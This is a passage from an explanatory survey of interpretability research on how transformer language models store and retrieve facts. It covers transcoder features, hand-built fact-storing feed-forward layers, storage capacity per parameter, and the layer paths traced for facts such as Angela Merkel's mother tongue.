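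Real facts are rarely so arbitrary. The researchers compare many of them to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "child" needs its own entry. Some surnames suggest one famous athlete, and a name's cultural origin may hint at the sport. Related facts can also share structure, since a player's team usually determines the sport. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect little structure in the purely memorised part of a lookup, but it doesn't establish how large that part is. The researchers also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels and found these networks no easier to interpret, but they did not publish the details.

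### Replacing neurons with learned features

A transcoder swaps a feed-forward layer's neurons for learned features. In a simple form, it computes

z = ReLU(E x + b), output = D z

Here x is the layer's input, and each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The matrix E determines which inputs activate each feature, and D determines what each feature adds to the output. Training reduces the squared difference between this output and the real layer's output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

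A transcoder thus has the same key-value form as a feed-forward layer, but usually many more units. A single feature could respond to Michael Jordan and write "basketball", even if the real layer uses thousands of neurons to do the same.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and drew an attribution graph for each prompt. Each graph keeps the attention weights from the original run and includes error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. A feature's contribution to the next feature or to the answer is its activation multiplied by the connection weight, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contribute 3. The researchers then removed weak connections and manually grouped similar features.

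The graph for the question about Michael Jordan's sport has two routes to "basketball". One starts from features for Jordan, and the other starts from the word "sport" and promotes the names of sports in general. Chughtai and colleagues found a similar sum of subject and relation contributions in Pythia.

### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

A model also has to handle names it has no facts about. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

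Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These appear to be active by default when the model responds to a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Jordan, features for him activate others that represent known entities and known answers, and these suppress the "can't answer" group.

The researchers tested this by changing the features' activations in the model itself. Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, so the graph probably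 shows only part of the mechanism.

Recognising a person's name is different from recalling a fact about them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For a less familiar researcher, Josh Batson, it declined without any intervention. A feature that marks a name as known therefore shouldn't count as evidence that the model has stored the requested fact.

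### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues' neuron experiment used a question about Dallas that Lindsey and colleagues had already studied with learned features. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by retrieving Texas and then its capital, or by using a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led to answers that weren't capitals.

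The strongest evidence for the intermediate step comes from an experiment that swapped the state. The researchers took the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a direct link between Dallas and Austin, it would not have switched to the new state's capital. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but they needed stronger interventions.

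The swap shows that the model can use a representation of the state to find the capital. Each feature summarises the computation of many neurons, so the swap does not identify which original neurons store the link between Texas and Austin.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs take the attention weights as given, so they do not explain why a head attends to "Dallas".

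Error nodes limit the explanation further. They make the graph's computation match the original model on one prompt, but nobody can interpret what they contain. The mismatch they correct can be large. In Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the best cross-layer transcoder, for the smallest GPT-2, reached a token accuracy of 59%, which presumably means that the replacement and the original model agreed on the next token that often. Goodfire describes this as consistent with Anthropic's own results.

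Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is also automatic. The method for changing features holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer, such as a switch to "Sacramento", as the most important evidence.

Transcoders therefore don't solve the problem that the Google DeepMind team couldn't solve. They can list in readable form what early layers produce for each name, but they don't explain how the original neurons produce it. Nanda and colleagues had expected a similar limitation in sparse autoencoders. They thought a very wide one might learn a feature for Michael Jordan but wouldn't explain how the layer's weights map his name to basketball.

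### Recall as one feature activating others

In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) proposes describing such lookups more generally as feature recall, in which one feature activates others that the weights associate with it. For example, the "Michael Jordan" feature would multiply a stored row of weights and so activate "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Beckmann contrasts this with how researchers often explain neural networks, as combining simple features into complex ones, such as when an image model builds a circle from edges.

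The term covers more than facts. A "bachelor" feature might activate "unmarried", which is part of the word's meaning, and a model can also recall a false association. Beckmann suggests that stored associations might count as a model's standing beliefs, as opposed to the beliefs active during a particular run.

Mathematically, combination and recall are two ways to read the same matrix multiplication. Each output is a weighted combination of all the inputs, but the whole output vector is also a sum of stored rows, each multiplied by one input. To separate the two empirically, Beckmann proposes a connectivity ratio for each output feature k:

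CR(k) = maxᵢ |w(i, k)| / Σᵢ |w(i, k)|

Here w(i, k) is the weight from input feature i to output feature k. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a ratio of 0.9, which would suggest recall, because one input dominates. Weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give a ratio of 0.4, which would suggest combination. Researchers would have to compute the ratio from the weights between learned features, such as those of a transcoder, because individual neurons mix several features.

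The proposal is conceptual, and Beckmann reports no experiments. The criterion could misclassify the basketball example: if 500 players' features each have the same weight to "plays basketball", the ratio is 1/500, and a table of 500 memorised facts counts as combination. Beckmann mentions a possible variant that multiplies each weight by the input's activation in a particular run. Under this variant, the ratio would be 1 if only Jordan's feature were active.

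Beckmann's idealised diagram also puts the whole lookup in one feed-forward layer, where the first matrix detects the name and the second supplies the facts. This is close to the single-step scheme that failed in Pythia, where the lookup was spread over five layers. The diagram may describe a transcoder's features better than the neurons they replace.

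## Feed-forward layers built by hand to store facts

In Pythia, looking up an athlete's sport takes about five layers, and nobody has managed to work out the process by examining the neurons. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a set of facts and calculating the weights of a feed-forward layer that stores them. They then know exactly how the layer works and can count how many facts fit into a given number of weights.

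### Three neurons for each pair

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, built a simple layer of this kind to study how attention learns to use stored facts. Their example facts include Jack, who was born in Boston and worked in New York, and Alice, who was born in New York and worked in Boston. Each person, relation and city has its own vector of length one, orthogonal to all the others, so its dot product is 1 with itself and 0 with any other. The layer receives the sum of the vectors for any two parts of a fact and must return the third.

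For each pair of a person and a city, the layer has three neurons, one for each part that could be missing. These are the neurons for Jack and Boston:

| Key | Value |
|---|---|
| Jack + born in | Boston |
| Jack + Boston | born in |
| Boston + born in | Jack |

The activation is the square of the dot product between the input and the key. Two people and two cities make four pairs, so the layer has twelve neurons. If the input is "Jack + born in", the four neurons whose values are cities respond as follows:

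| Key | Dot product | Activation | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack + born in | 2 | 4 | 4 × Boston |
| Jack + worked in | 1 | 1 | 1 × New York |
| Alice + born in | 1 | 1 | 1 × New York |
| Alice + worked in | 0 | 0 | nothing |

Boston scores 4 and New York 2. The other eight neurons give a score of 1 to each person and each relation, so Boston is the top answer. The paper's proof gives wrong answers a score of 1, apparently because it counts only one of the two partial matches, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. The squaring is essential because without it, one full match would count as much as two half matches, and the cities would tie at 2.

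The layer can also return Jack when the input is "Boston + born in". It works in every direction because it has separate neurons for each, unlike a ROME edit, which works in only one.

This design requires a very large layer. With 1,000 people and 1,000 cities, it needs three million neurons, even if there are only two relations and therefore 2,000 facts. Orthogonal vectors also need one dimension for each person, relation and city, or about 2,000, so the layer has about 12 billion weights. Leaving out the neurons for pairs with no fact would reduce this to about 24 million. That is still 12,000 weights per fact, although choosing one city out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information.

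Huang and colleagues chose this design because it is simple, and they point to more efficient ones. When they trained the feed-forward layer instead of building it by hand, attention learned to use it in a similar way. This result is only about attention, so the trained feed-forward weights may still look quite different from the hand-built ones.

One neuron can also hold several answers. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) describes a layer with one neuron per vocabulary token. Each neuron's value vector is the sum of the output vectors of possible next tokens, each weighted by the logarithm of its probability. These logarithms are never positive, so the layer only lowers scores. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering the score of every token except "Seattle" has the same effect as raising the score of "Seattle".

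### Interference between facts

To store facts more cheaply, a layer has to use the same weights for many of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start with a single matrix, the kind of memory that ROME assumes. For each fact t, with input vector e_t and answer vector u_t, they add the product u_t e_tᵀ to the matrix. When the input is e_x, the score of an answer y is

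score(y) = Σ_t (u_y · u_t)(e_t · e_x)

For the right answer, the term for the fact itself is 1, and all the other terms are interference. If the vectors are orthogonal, there is no interference, but a matrix with d dimensions can then store only d facts.

Random vectors allow many more facts to be stored. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√d, so most interference terms are about 1/d, with random signs. For N facts, they add up to about √N/d. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, that is 0.1, far below the right answer's score of 1. With 100,000 facts it is 0.32, and some of the 100,000 wrong answers will probably outscore the right one by chance. Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of facts can grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, d², and they show the same for a feed-forward layer.

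The result for a single matrix holds only if every input has a different answer. If many landmarks are in Seattle, each of them adds a little to Seattle's score whenever the input is a landmark somewhere else. The capacity may then fall to about d facts.

### Solving for the weights

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculate the weights of a gated layer in three steps:

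1. They give each answer a short code, a list of numbers obtained by multiplying a suitable output vector by a random matrix.
2. For each number in the code, they build a group of neurons that returns exactly the right value for every input.
3. They use the same random matrix to expand the code into a full output vector, and merge this step into the layer's last matrix.

The code's length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers, because random projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors.

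The paper explains the second step with a simplified case, which we apply here to athletes' names. Suppose every word has its own coordinate, and the vector for a full name has 1 at the first name, −1 at the surname and 0 everywhere else. There is one neuron per word, and its gate opens only if that word's coordinate is positive. For "Michael Jordan", only the "Michael" neuron opens. That neuron's second input vector has a separate weight for each surname, and we can set the weight for "Jordan" so that the neuron returns 1, for basketball. "Michael Duncan" uses a different weight in the same neuron, so it can return 0. One neuron can therefore store a number for every surname without interference.

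Real inputs don't fit this simple case, so for the general case Dugan and colleagues choose the gate vectors at random and solve a system of linear equations for the neurons' other input vectors. For almost any set of inputs, a solution exists if the number of neurons in the group times the number of dimensions is at least the number of facts.

If each of F inputs can have any of V answers, there are V^F possible sets of facts, so any method needs at least F log₂ V bits to tell them apart. When the answer vectors are well spread out, the number of weights in this construction also grows in proportion to F log V. However, this counts weights as exact numbers, and a weight with unlimited digits could hold any amount of information. Dugan and colleagues show that, for the simplified inputs, the number of bits reaches the limit too.

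### Adding up the answers

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, have a simpler recipe, with no equations to solve. They choose both input vectors of every neuron, gᵢ and uᵢ, at random, and leave out the nonlinear function of the gate. The value vector of neuron i is then a sum over all facts:

vᵢ = Σ_t (k_t · gᵢ)(k_t · uᵢ) a_t

Here k_t is the input vector of fact t and a_t is its answer vector. Each neuron's value is therefore a mixture of all the answers, weighted by how strongly the neuron fires on the corresponding inputs. A Hebbian memory also stores pairs by adding up products like these. For a new input z, the layer returns approximately the sum of all the answers, each weighted by the squared dot product of k_t and z.

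Suppose, with invented numbers, that the input vectors for the Space Needle and the Colosseum have a dot product of 0.6, and that the vectors for Seattle and Rome are orthogonal. When we ask about the Space Needle, Seattle scores 1 and Rome scores 0.6² = 0.36. The margin, the right answer's score minus the wrong one's, is 0.64. If the layer also stores two more Roman landmarks whose input vectors each have a dot product of 0.6 with the Space Needle's, Rome scores 1.08 and the layer gives the wrong answer.

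For evenly spread random vectors, Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest margin over all facts is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where m is the number of neurons, d the number of dimensions and C a constant. The margin is positive once the number of weights, which is proportional to md, exceeds a multiple of F log F. Going from 1,000 facts to a million doubles log F, so the layer needs 2,000 times as many weights.

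The paper's title refers to another of its theorems, which states that any feed-forward layer can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory of example inputs and the layer's own outputs, after a correction for correlations between activations. This algebraic identity holds even for random weights, provided the correction exists, so it does not show which facts training has stored.

Layers trained by gradient descent are still more efficient than built ones, needing about 20 times fewer parameters than the 2025 construction. Garcia and colleagues narrowed the gap to 6 to 10 times with a version that fits all three matrices to the data by least squares. The parameter count grows with the number of facts at about the same rate in built and trained layers, but this is weak evidence that they work in the same way, because any method close to the information limit must have a similar growth rate. The constructions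 prove that one layer can hold many facts in shared neurons, but the layers in a real model may do this differently.

### Crowded vectors

The vectors in language models are not evenly spread, which makes some sets of answers harder to store. In an extreme case from Dugan and colleagues, one answer has the vector (1, 0) and another has (2, 0). If a layer outputs (1, 0) to select the first answer, the first scores 1 but the second scores 2. The layer has to output something like (−1, 0) instead, so that the first answer scores higher, at −1 compared with −2.

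Dugan and colleagues measure this difficulty by how clearly the best possible output for each answer can separate that answer from every other. They call the worst case over all answers the decodability. Decodability explained more than 97% of the variation in the layer size needed to store a fixed number of facts, for both hand-built and trained layers. The number of weights in their construction grows with the inverse square of decodability.

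Whitening can improve decodability by rescaling the answer vectors so that they spread equally in all directions. The layer is built for the rescaled vectors, and its last matrix reverses the rescaling. For badly crowded vectors, this cut the number of parameters by a factor of up to 32.

Garcia and colleagues also consider how crowded the inputs are, and whether the facts that an input wrongly activates are those with the most confusable answers. Each factor multiplies the interference, and the number of parameters the layer needs grows with the square of the interference. If the inputs interfere twice as much, the layer needs four times as many parameters.

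### Using a built layer in a transformer

In these tests the layer receives exactly the vector it was designed for, but in a transformer, attention also mixes in information from other tokens. A fact with a margin of 0.01 may be retrieved correctly from the exact vector but incorrectly after a small disturbance. Garcia and colleagues confirmed this by putting layers of different sizes into a one-layer transformer. Accuracy rose only once the margins were clearly above zero.

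Both papers test this with sequences in which only one token is meaningful, and the model has to work out the answer from that token. Dugan and colleagues froze the feed-forward layer and trained the rest of the model around it. To check whether the model had memorised the answers in its attention weights, they replaced the layer with one that stored different facts. The model gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy, so it was reading them from the layer. To get this result, they had to change the transformer considerably, for example by removing the residual connections and fixing two of the attention matrices so that attention passed vectors on unchanged.

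Whitened layers store more facts, but their outputs change more sharply when the input changes slightly, and the transformer could retrieve a smaller share of the facts they stored.

Dugan and colleagues also tried the swap on sentences about books and their authors. After they replaced one fact-storing layer with another, a one-layer model named the new authors with over 99% accuracy, and its loss on all other tokens rose by only about 3%. But they had trained both layers rather than calculating their weights. They had also given the model a separate module for ordinary language, which partly explains why the loss on other tokens rose so little.

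Garcia and colleagues compared swapping in a new layer with editing the existing one on the same kind of task. When they changed 10% of the facts, swapping in a trained layer gave an editing score of 0.999 out of 1, against 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the best existing method they tried. A layer with calculated weights scored above 0.98. Swapping requires a complete list of the facts the layer should hold, which nobody has for a real language model.

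### How many bits fit

Researchers measure capacity by training whole models and counting what they have learned. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They chose all of these at random except the place of work, which follows from the employer. A university drawn from a list of 300 carries 8.2 bits of information, and a person's attributes total about 47 bits, not counting the name. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored, then divided this by its number of parameters.

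Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not reduce this capacity, while rounding to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

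That estimate assumes ideal training data. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used uniformly random data, which leaves nothing to generalise from, so everything the model learns is memorisation. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of increasing size until the amount memorised levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with small transformers and random labels, and found only 0.78 bits per parameter.

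| Study | Training data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Uniformly random data | 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the second as a refinement of the first. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also have to learn the English sentences that express them. Morris and colleagues count every memorised bit of their data. None of these figures shows where in a model the facts are stored, since they all divide by the total number of parameters.

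### Storing facts in attention

Attention matrices can store facts too. Nichani and colleagues study a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. They prove that it can do this perfectly if it has enough attention weights or enough feed-forward weights. In both cases, the number needed can be roughly proportional to the number of facts. When attention stores the facts, the matrices that transform the information it moves also store them.

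The guarantee for attention also requires the vectors to have at least as many dimensions as there are relations, and at least as many as there are possible answers to any one relation. Storing 50,000 facts (five relations for each of 10,000 people, with 1,000 possible answers per relation) then takes roughly 10 million attention weights, ignoring constants and logarithms. The feed-forward version needs only about 50,000 feed-forward weights, although attention still has to pick out the subject and the relation. Attention is therefore guaranteed to store a comparable number of facts per weight only if the number of relations is about equal to the number of possible answers per relation. These are sufficient conditions, so a cleverer arrangement might need fewer weights.

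Allen-Zhu and Li tested the same question by training models with smaller feed-forward layers or none. With 1,000 exposures per fact, even the models without feed-forward layers stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Removing these layers also removes most of a transformer's parameters, so total capacity still falls unless the rest of the model grows. Facts in these models had to be stored elsewhere, but a model with both attention and feed-forward layers might still store most of its facts in the feed-forward ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Qwen stores facts in its early attention layers.

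## Angela Merkel's mother tongue and the many routes to one fact

A single hand-built feed-forward layer can return a fact, but Pythia used about five layers to look up an athlete's sport. Hochman and colleagues asked which layers a newer model needs for a given fact, and whether it could retrieve the fact using different ones. They studied LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they chose 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly with a single token. In their example, the model should continue "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

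### Locking the name

The lock operation freezes the vectors at the name's tokens after a chosen layer. Every later layer receives the same vectors at those tokens, while all other positions run normally and can still attend to them. If the model still answers "German", the name needs no further processing after that layer.

Hochman and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which this works. In the Merkel example, locking too early makes the model answer with a word like "The", while locking after layer 9 gives "German". The earliest working layer averaged 4.6 in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, but some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or even 20.

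A locked vector, like a restored state in causal tracing, may not yet contain "German", because later layers at the end of the prompt could still supply the language. The relation also comes before the name in this prompt, as in most of the others, so attention may already have brought "mother tongue" to the name. Too few prompts had the opposite order to show clearly whether the order matters.

### Skipping layers

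The isolate operation tests whether a chosen set of layers, called a path, is enough to retrieve the fact. The first layer in the path receives the name's embedding, and each later one receives the output of the path layer before it. The skipped layers receive vectors from a run with a substitute name, such as Bill Gates, that has the same number of tokens but a different answer ("English"). This substitution stops other positions from picking up information about Merkel from the skipped layers.

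The search for Merkel's path proceeds as follows:

1. The lock has shown that layer 9 is sufficient, so the search goes no higher.
2. Feeding Merkel's embedding directly into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so this jump is too long.
3. Feeding it into layer 4 gives "German", so the model can do without the layers below.
4. From the output of layer 4, the longest jump that works leads to layer 8. Layers 5 to 7 now process Gates instead of Merkel.
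5. The search continues from layer 8 until locking the latest output gives the right answer.

The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. In LLaMA, 33.1% of paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 78.6% in Qwen, but the average number of skipped layers was only 0.7 in LLaMA and 2.0 in Qwen. The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen much better than LLaMA, where two-thirds of paths use every layer up to their end point.

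The search is greedy, meaning it always takes the longest jump available. It can miss shorter paths, because a smaller first jump might allow a much longer second one.

### A second path

Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the name to be ready by the earliest sufficient layer. This gave a different path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen.

| Average | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
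|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Last layer | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

Two paths count as different if they are not identical, so they may share layers. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the start of the primary path also worked when joined to the end of the alternative path. In some of these combinations, several layers from one path replaced a single layer of the other.

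The location of the alternative path depends partly on the method. When Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers the most recent vectors from the path instead of Gates's, the number of steps hardly changed, but the alternative paths now ended at layer 17.7 in LLaMA and 20.9 in Qwen. They suspect that the conflicting information about Gates had forced the model to compute the answer earlier.

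### Is the final vector enough?

Four further tests examined the vectors at the end of each path by changing what other layers receive at the name:

- **Knockout** runs the path, then gives all later layers the substitute's vectors.
- **Downstream injection** gives the final vectors to all later layers and the substitute's to all earlier ones.
- **Path plus continuation** gives the final vectors to the path's own layers and all later ones, and the substitute's only to the skipped layers.
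- **Global broadcast** gives the final vectors to every layer.

The table shows how often the model then failed to give the right answer.

| Test | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 99.5% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Downstream injection | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| Path plus continuation | 34.5% | 48.3% | 53.2% | 64.6% |
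| Global broadcast | 37.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 78.7% |

The knockout results show that later layers almost always still have to read the name after the path ends. This fits the three-step account, in which attention extracts the answer from an enriched subject.

Downstream injection shows that the final vectors alone are often not enough, and Hochman and colleagues conclude that the prediction also uses earlier vectors from the path. Information about Gates passed on by the early layers might instead explain some of the failures, but not all of them, since a global broadcast removes Gates entirely and still often fails. But the broadcast also gives early layers more processed vectors than they normally receive, which could itself cause failures.

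Another test separated a layer's effect on the name from what it passes to later positions. The researchers gave a path layer the substitute's vectors as input but restored its correct output at the name. In 50.1% of LLaMA's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, at least one layer also had to pass on information about the real entity. To the researchers' surprise, about 15% of all paths needed this at layer 0, before any feed-forward layer had processed the name. One possible reason is that later positions sometimes use a fragment of the name directly, as with the attention head that links "van" to "Amsterdam".

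### Self-repair

When a researcher removes a component from a network with spare routes, the other routes can mask the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output from other CounterFact prompts, then used vocabulary projection to measure how much each later layer contributed to the original top token. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

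Late feed-forward layers often lower the top token's score. When an attention layer that promotes the token was missing, they too compensated, by lowering the score less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attention layer adds 5 to the score of "German", a later one adds 1, and a feed-forward layer subtracts 2. The total is 4. Removing the first attention layer would lower it to −1 if the other layers stayed the same. But if the later attention layer now adds 3 and the feed-forward layer subtracts only 0.5, the total is 2.5. These changes recover 3.5 of the 5 lost points, or 70%, about what McGrath and colleagues measured in the middle layers.

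The model showed this resilience even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Because of this resilience, a small drop after removing a component does not show that the component was unimportant.

Layers also adjust to one another in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in several models, including LLaMA 3.1 8B. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two additions. If both additions have length 10, the second cancels 2 units of the first. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Skipping a layer may therefore sometimes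 remove content that the next layer would have partly cancelled.

### Paths that appear only under intervention

Hochman and colleagues concede that the model may not use their alternative paths in a normal run. The layers might be able to process Merkel's name when forced to, even though the model normally finishes processing it earlier.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how patching can activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose a feed-forward layer has two activations. The first is 1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for another, but the output matrix multiplies it by 0. The second affects the output, but is 0 for both kinds of prompt. Patching only the component along (1, 1) from a prompt of the first kind into one of the second kind changes the latter's activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), so the second activation now affects the output, although it was 0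 in both original runs.

The paper found a case like this in the smallest GPT-2. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Hochman and colleagues patch whole vectors, so this illusion doesn't apply directly to their results. Even so, a route that works during an intervention may not contribute to the model's ordinary answers.

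Finding two sufficient paths is also different from observing self-repair, where a network compensates after damage. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour perfectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and distinguishes them from self-repair. A search that returns one sufficient path may therefore have found only one of many.

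### Distributed processing and distributed storage

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers, but their results support distributed processing more directly than distributed storage. In a three-layer path, for example, the first layer might join "Angela" to "Merkel", the second might add "German", and the third might put the result into a form that attention can read. Removing any of these layers would break the path, but only the second would store the fact.

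The method also can't separate the effects of attention and the feed-forward part of a layer, because it includes or skips both together. A layer could be necessary because of either part, and their relative importance may vary between models, as it did when Choe and colleagues tested the two separately.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, also found redundancy among feed-forward neurons, but at the end of the prompt rather than at the name. The questions had two steps, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Where the full set had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it for 3 of 10 questions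 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

Such separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer had led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it had led by more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results. Still, a narrow lead is easy to overturn, so many different changes may overturn it even if the neurons are not true substitutes for one another. Hochman and colleagues' criterion has the opposite weakness, because if "German" leads by a wide margin, a path can lose much of the evidence for it and still count as sufficient.

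They suggest that distributed computation explains why, as Hase and colleagues found, tracing does not reveal the best layer to edit. If retrieving a fact takes several transformations, an edit could succeed at any necessary one, even in a layer that doesn't hold the fact. They did not test this explanation with edits. If it is right, edits should work better in the layers on a fact's path than in those the path skips. Redundancy alone could make edits harder, because changing one route would leave the other intact.

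### One neuron for one entity

Some evidence suggests a much more local mechanism. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for feed-forward neurons that each respond to a single entity. For each of 200 well-known entities, they chose the neuron that fired most strongly and consistently at the last token of the name, across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump". For 99% of the entities, that neuron was in layers 0 to 5.

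Multiplying the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3 lowered a normalised score for recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump was 0.996. Suppression was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 neurons.

The researchers also replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position an average entity vector, and activated the named entity's neuron there. They tried this on 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. The first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the best activation strength separately for each entity, which probably inflates the result.

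The effect is much weaker in other models. By a stricter criterion, 75 of 131 entities passed the activation test in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 5 of 40 did in the instruction-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, and the evidence was also weaker in Qwen3 8B. Some neurons may respond to a word rather than an entity, since Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy.

Even where the effect is strong, facts may still be distributed across the network, because a neuron can identify Obama without storing his birthplace or his wife's name. Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as access points to knowledge stored elsewhere in the network.

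### Retrieving the language without the name

If the model must identify Merkel before it can retrieve her language, her name should be recoverable somewhere along the path. Hochman and colleagues tested this with a method called Patchscopes. They took the vector at the last token of the name from each path layer, inserted it into an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model wrote out the full name. They excluded the few entities with single-token names.

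The full name appeared for only 12.9% of primary paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen. It appeared even less often for alternative paths (9.1% and 6.6%), although those paths continue into deeper layers. Hochman and colleagues conclude that a model can often retrieve an attribute without first forming a state from which this method can decode the entity's name.

The model may still identify Merkel before it answers. A vector might represent her in a form that later layers can use but that the new prompt fails to turn into her name. Or it might contain only enough information to indicate a German politician, which would be sufficient for her mother tongue but not for her name. Naming her is also a stricter test, because the model needs several correct tokens in a row for "Angela Merkel" but only one for "German".

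## Scoring a recalled fact by its first token

Most studies of recall test only one token. They end the prompt just before the object, run the model once and check which token it predicts next. Geva and colleagues accept the start of a name, such as "Wash", while Hochman and colleagues consider only single-word answers.

Researchers score only the first token mainly for convenience. One run gives one probability, so a researcher can replace a vector at "le" in layer 15 and measure how the probability of "Seattle" changes. A two-token answer takes a second run, and the researcher has to decide whether to replace the vector there too and how to combine the two probabilities. The second token may also be weak evidence that the model recalled the fact, since a model that has written "Wash" can add "ington" based on how English words are spelled.

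Scoring only the first token can accept a wrong name that starts with the same token as the correct one, or reject a correct name that starts with an unexpected token. In a study of 47 relations, the size of the problem varied from one relation to another.

### A relation as a linear map

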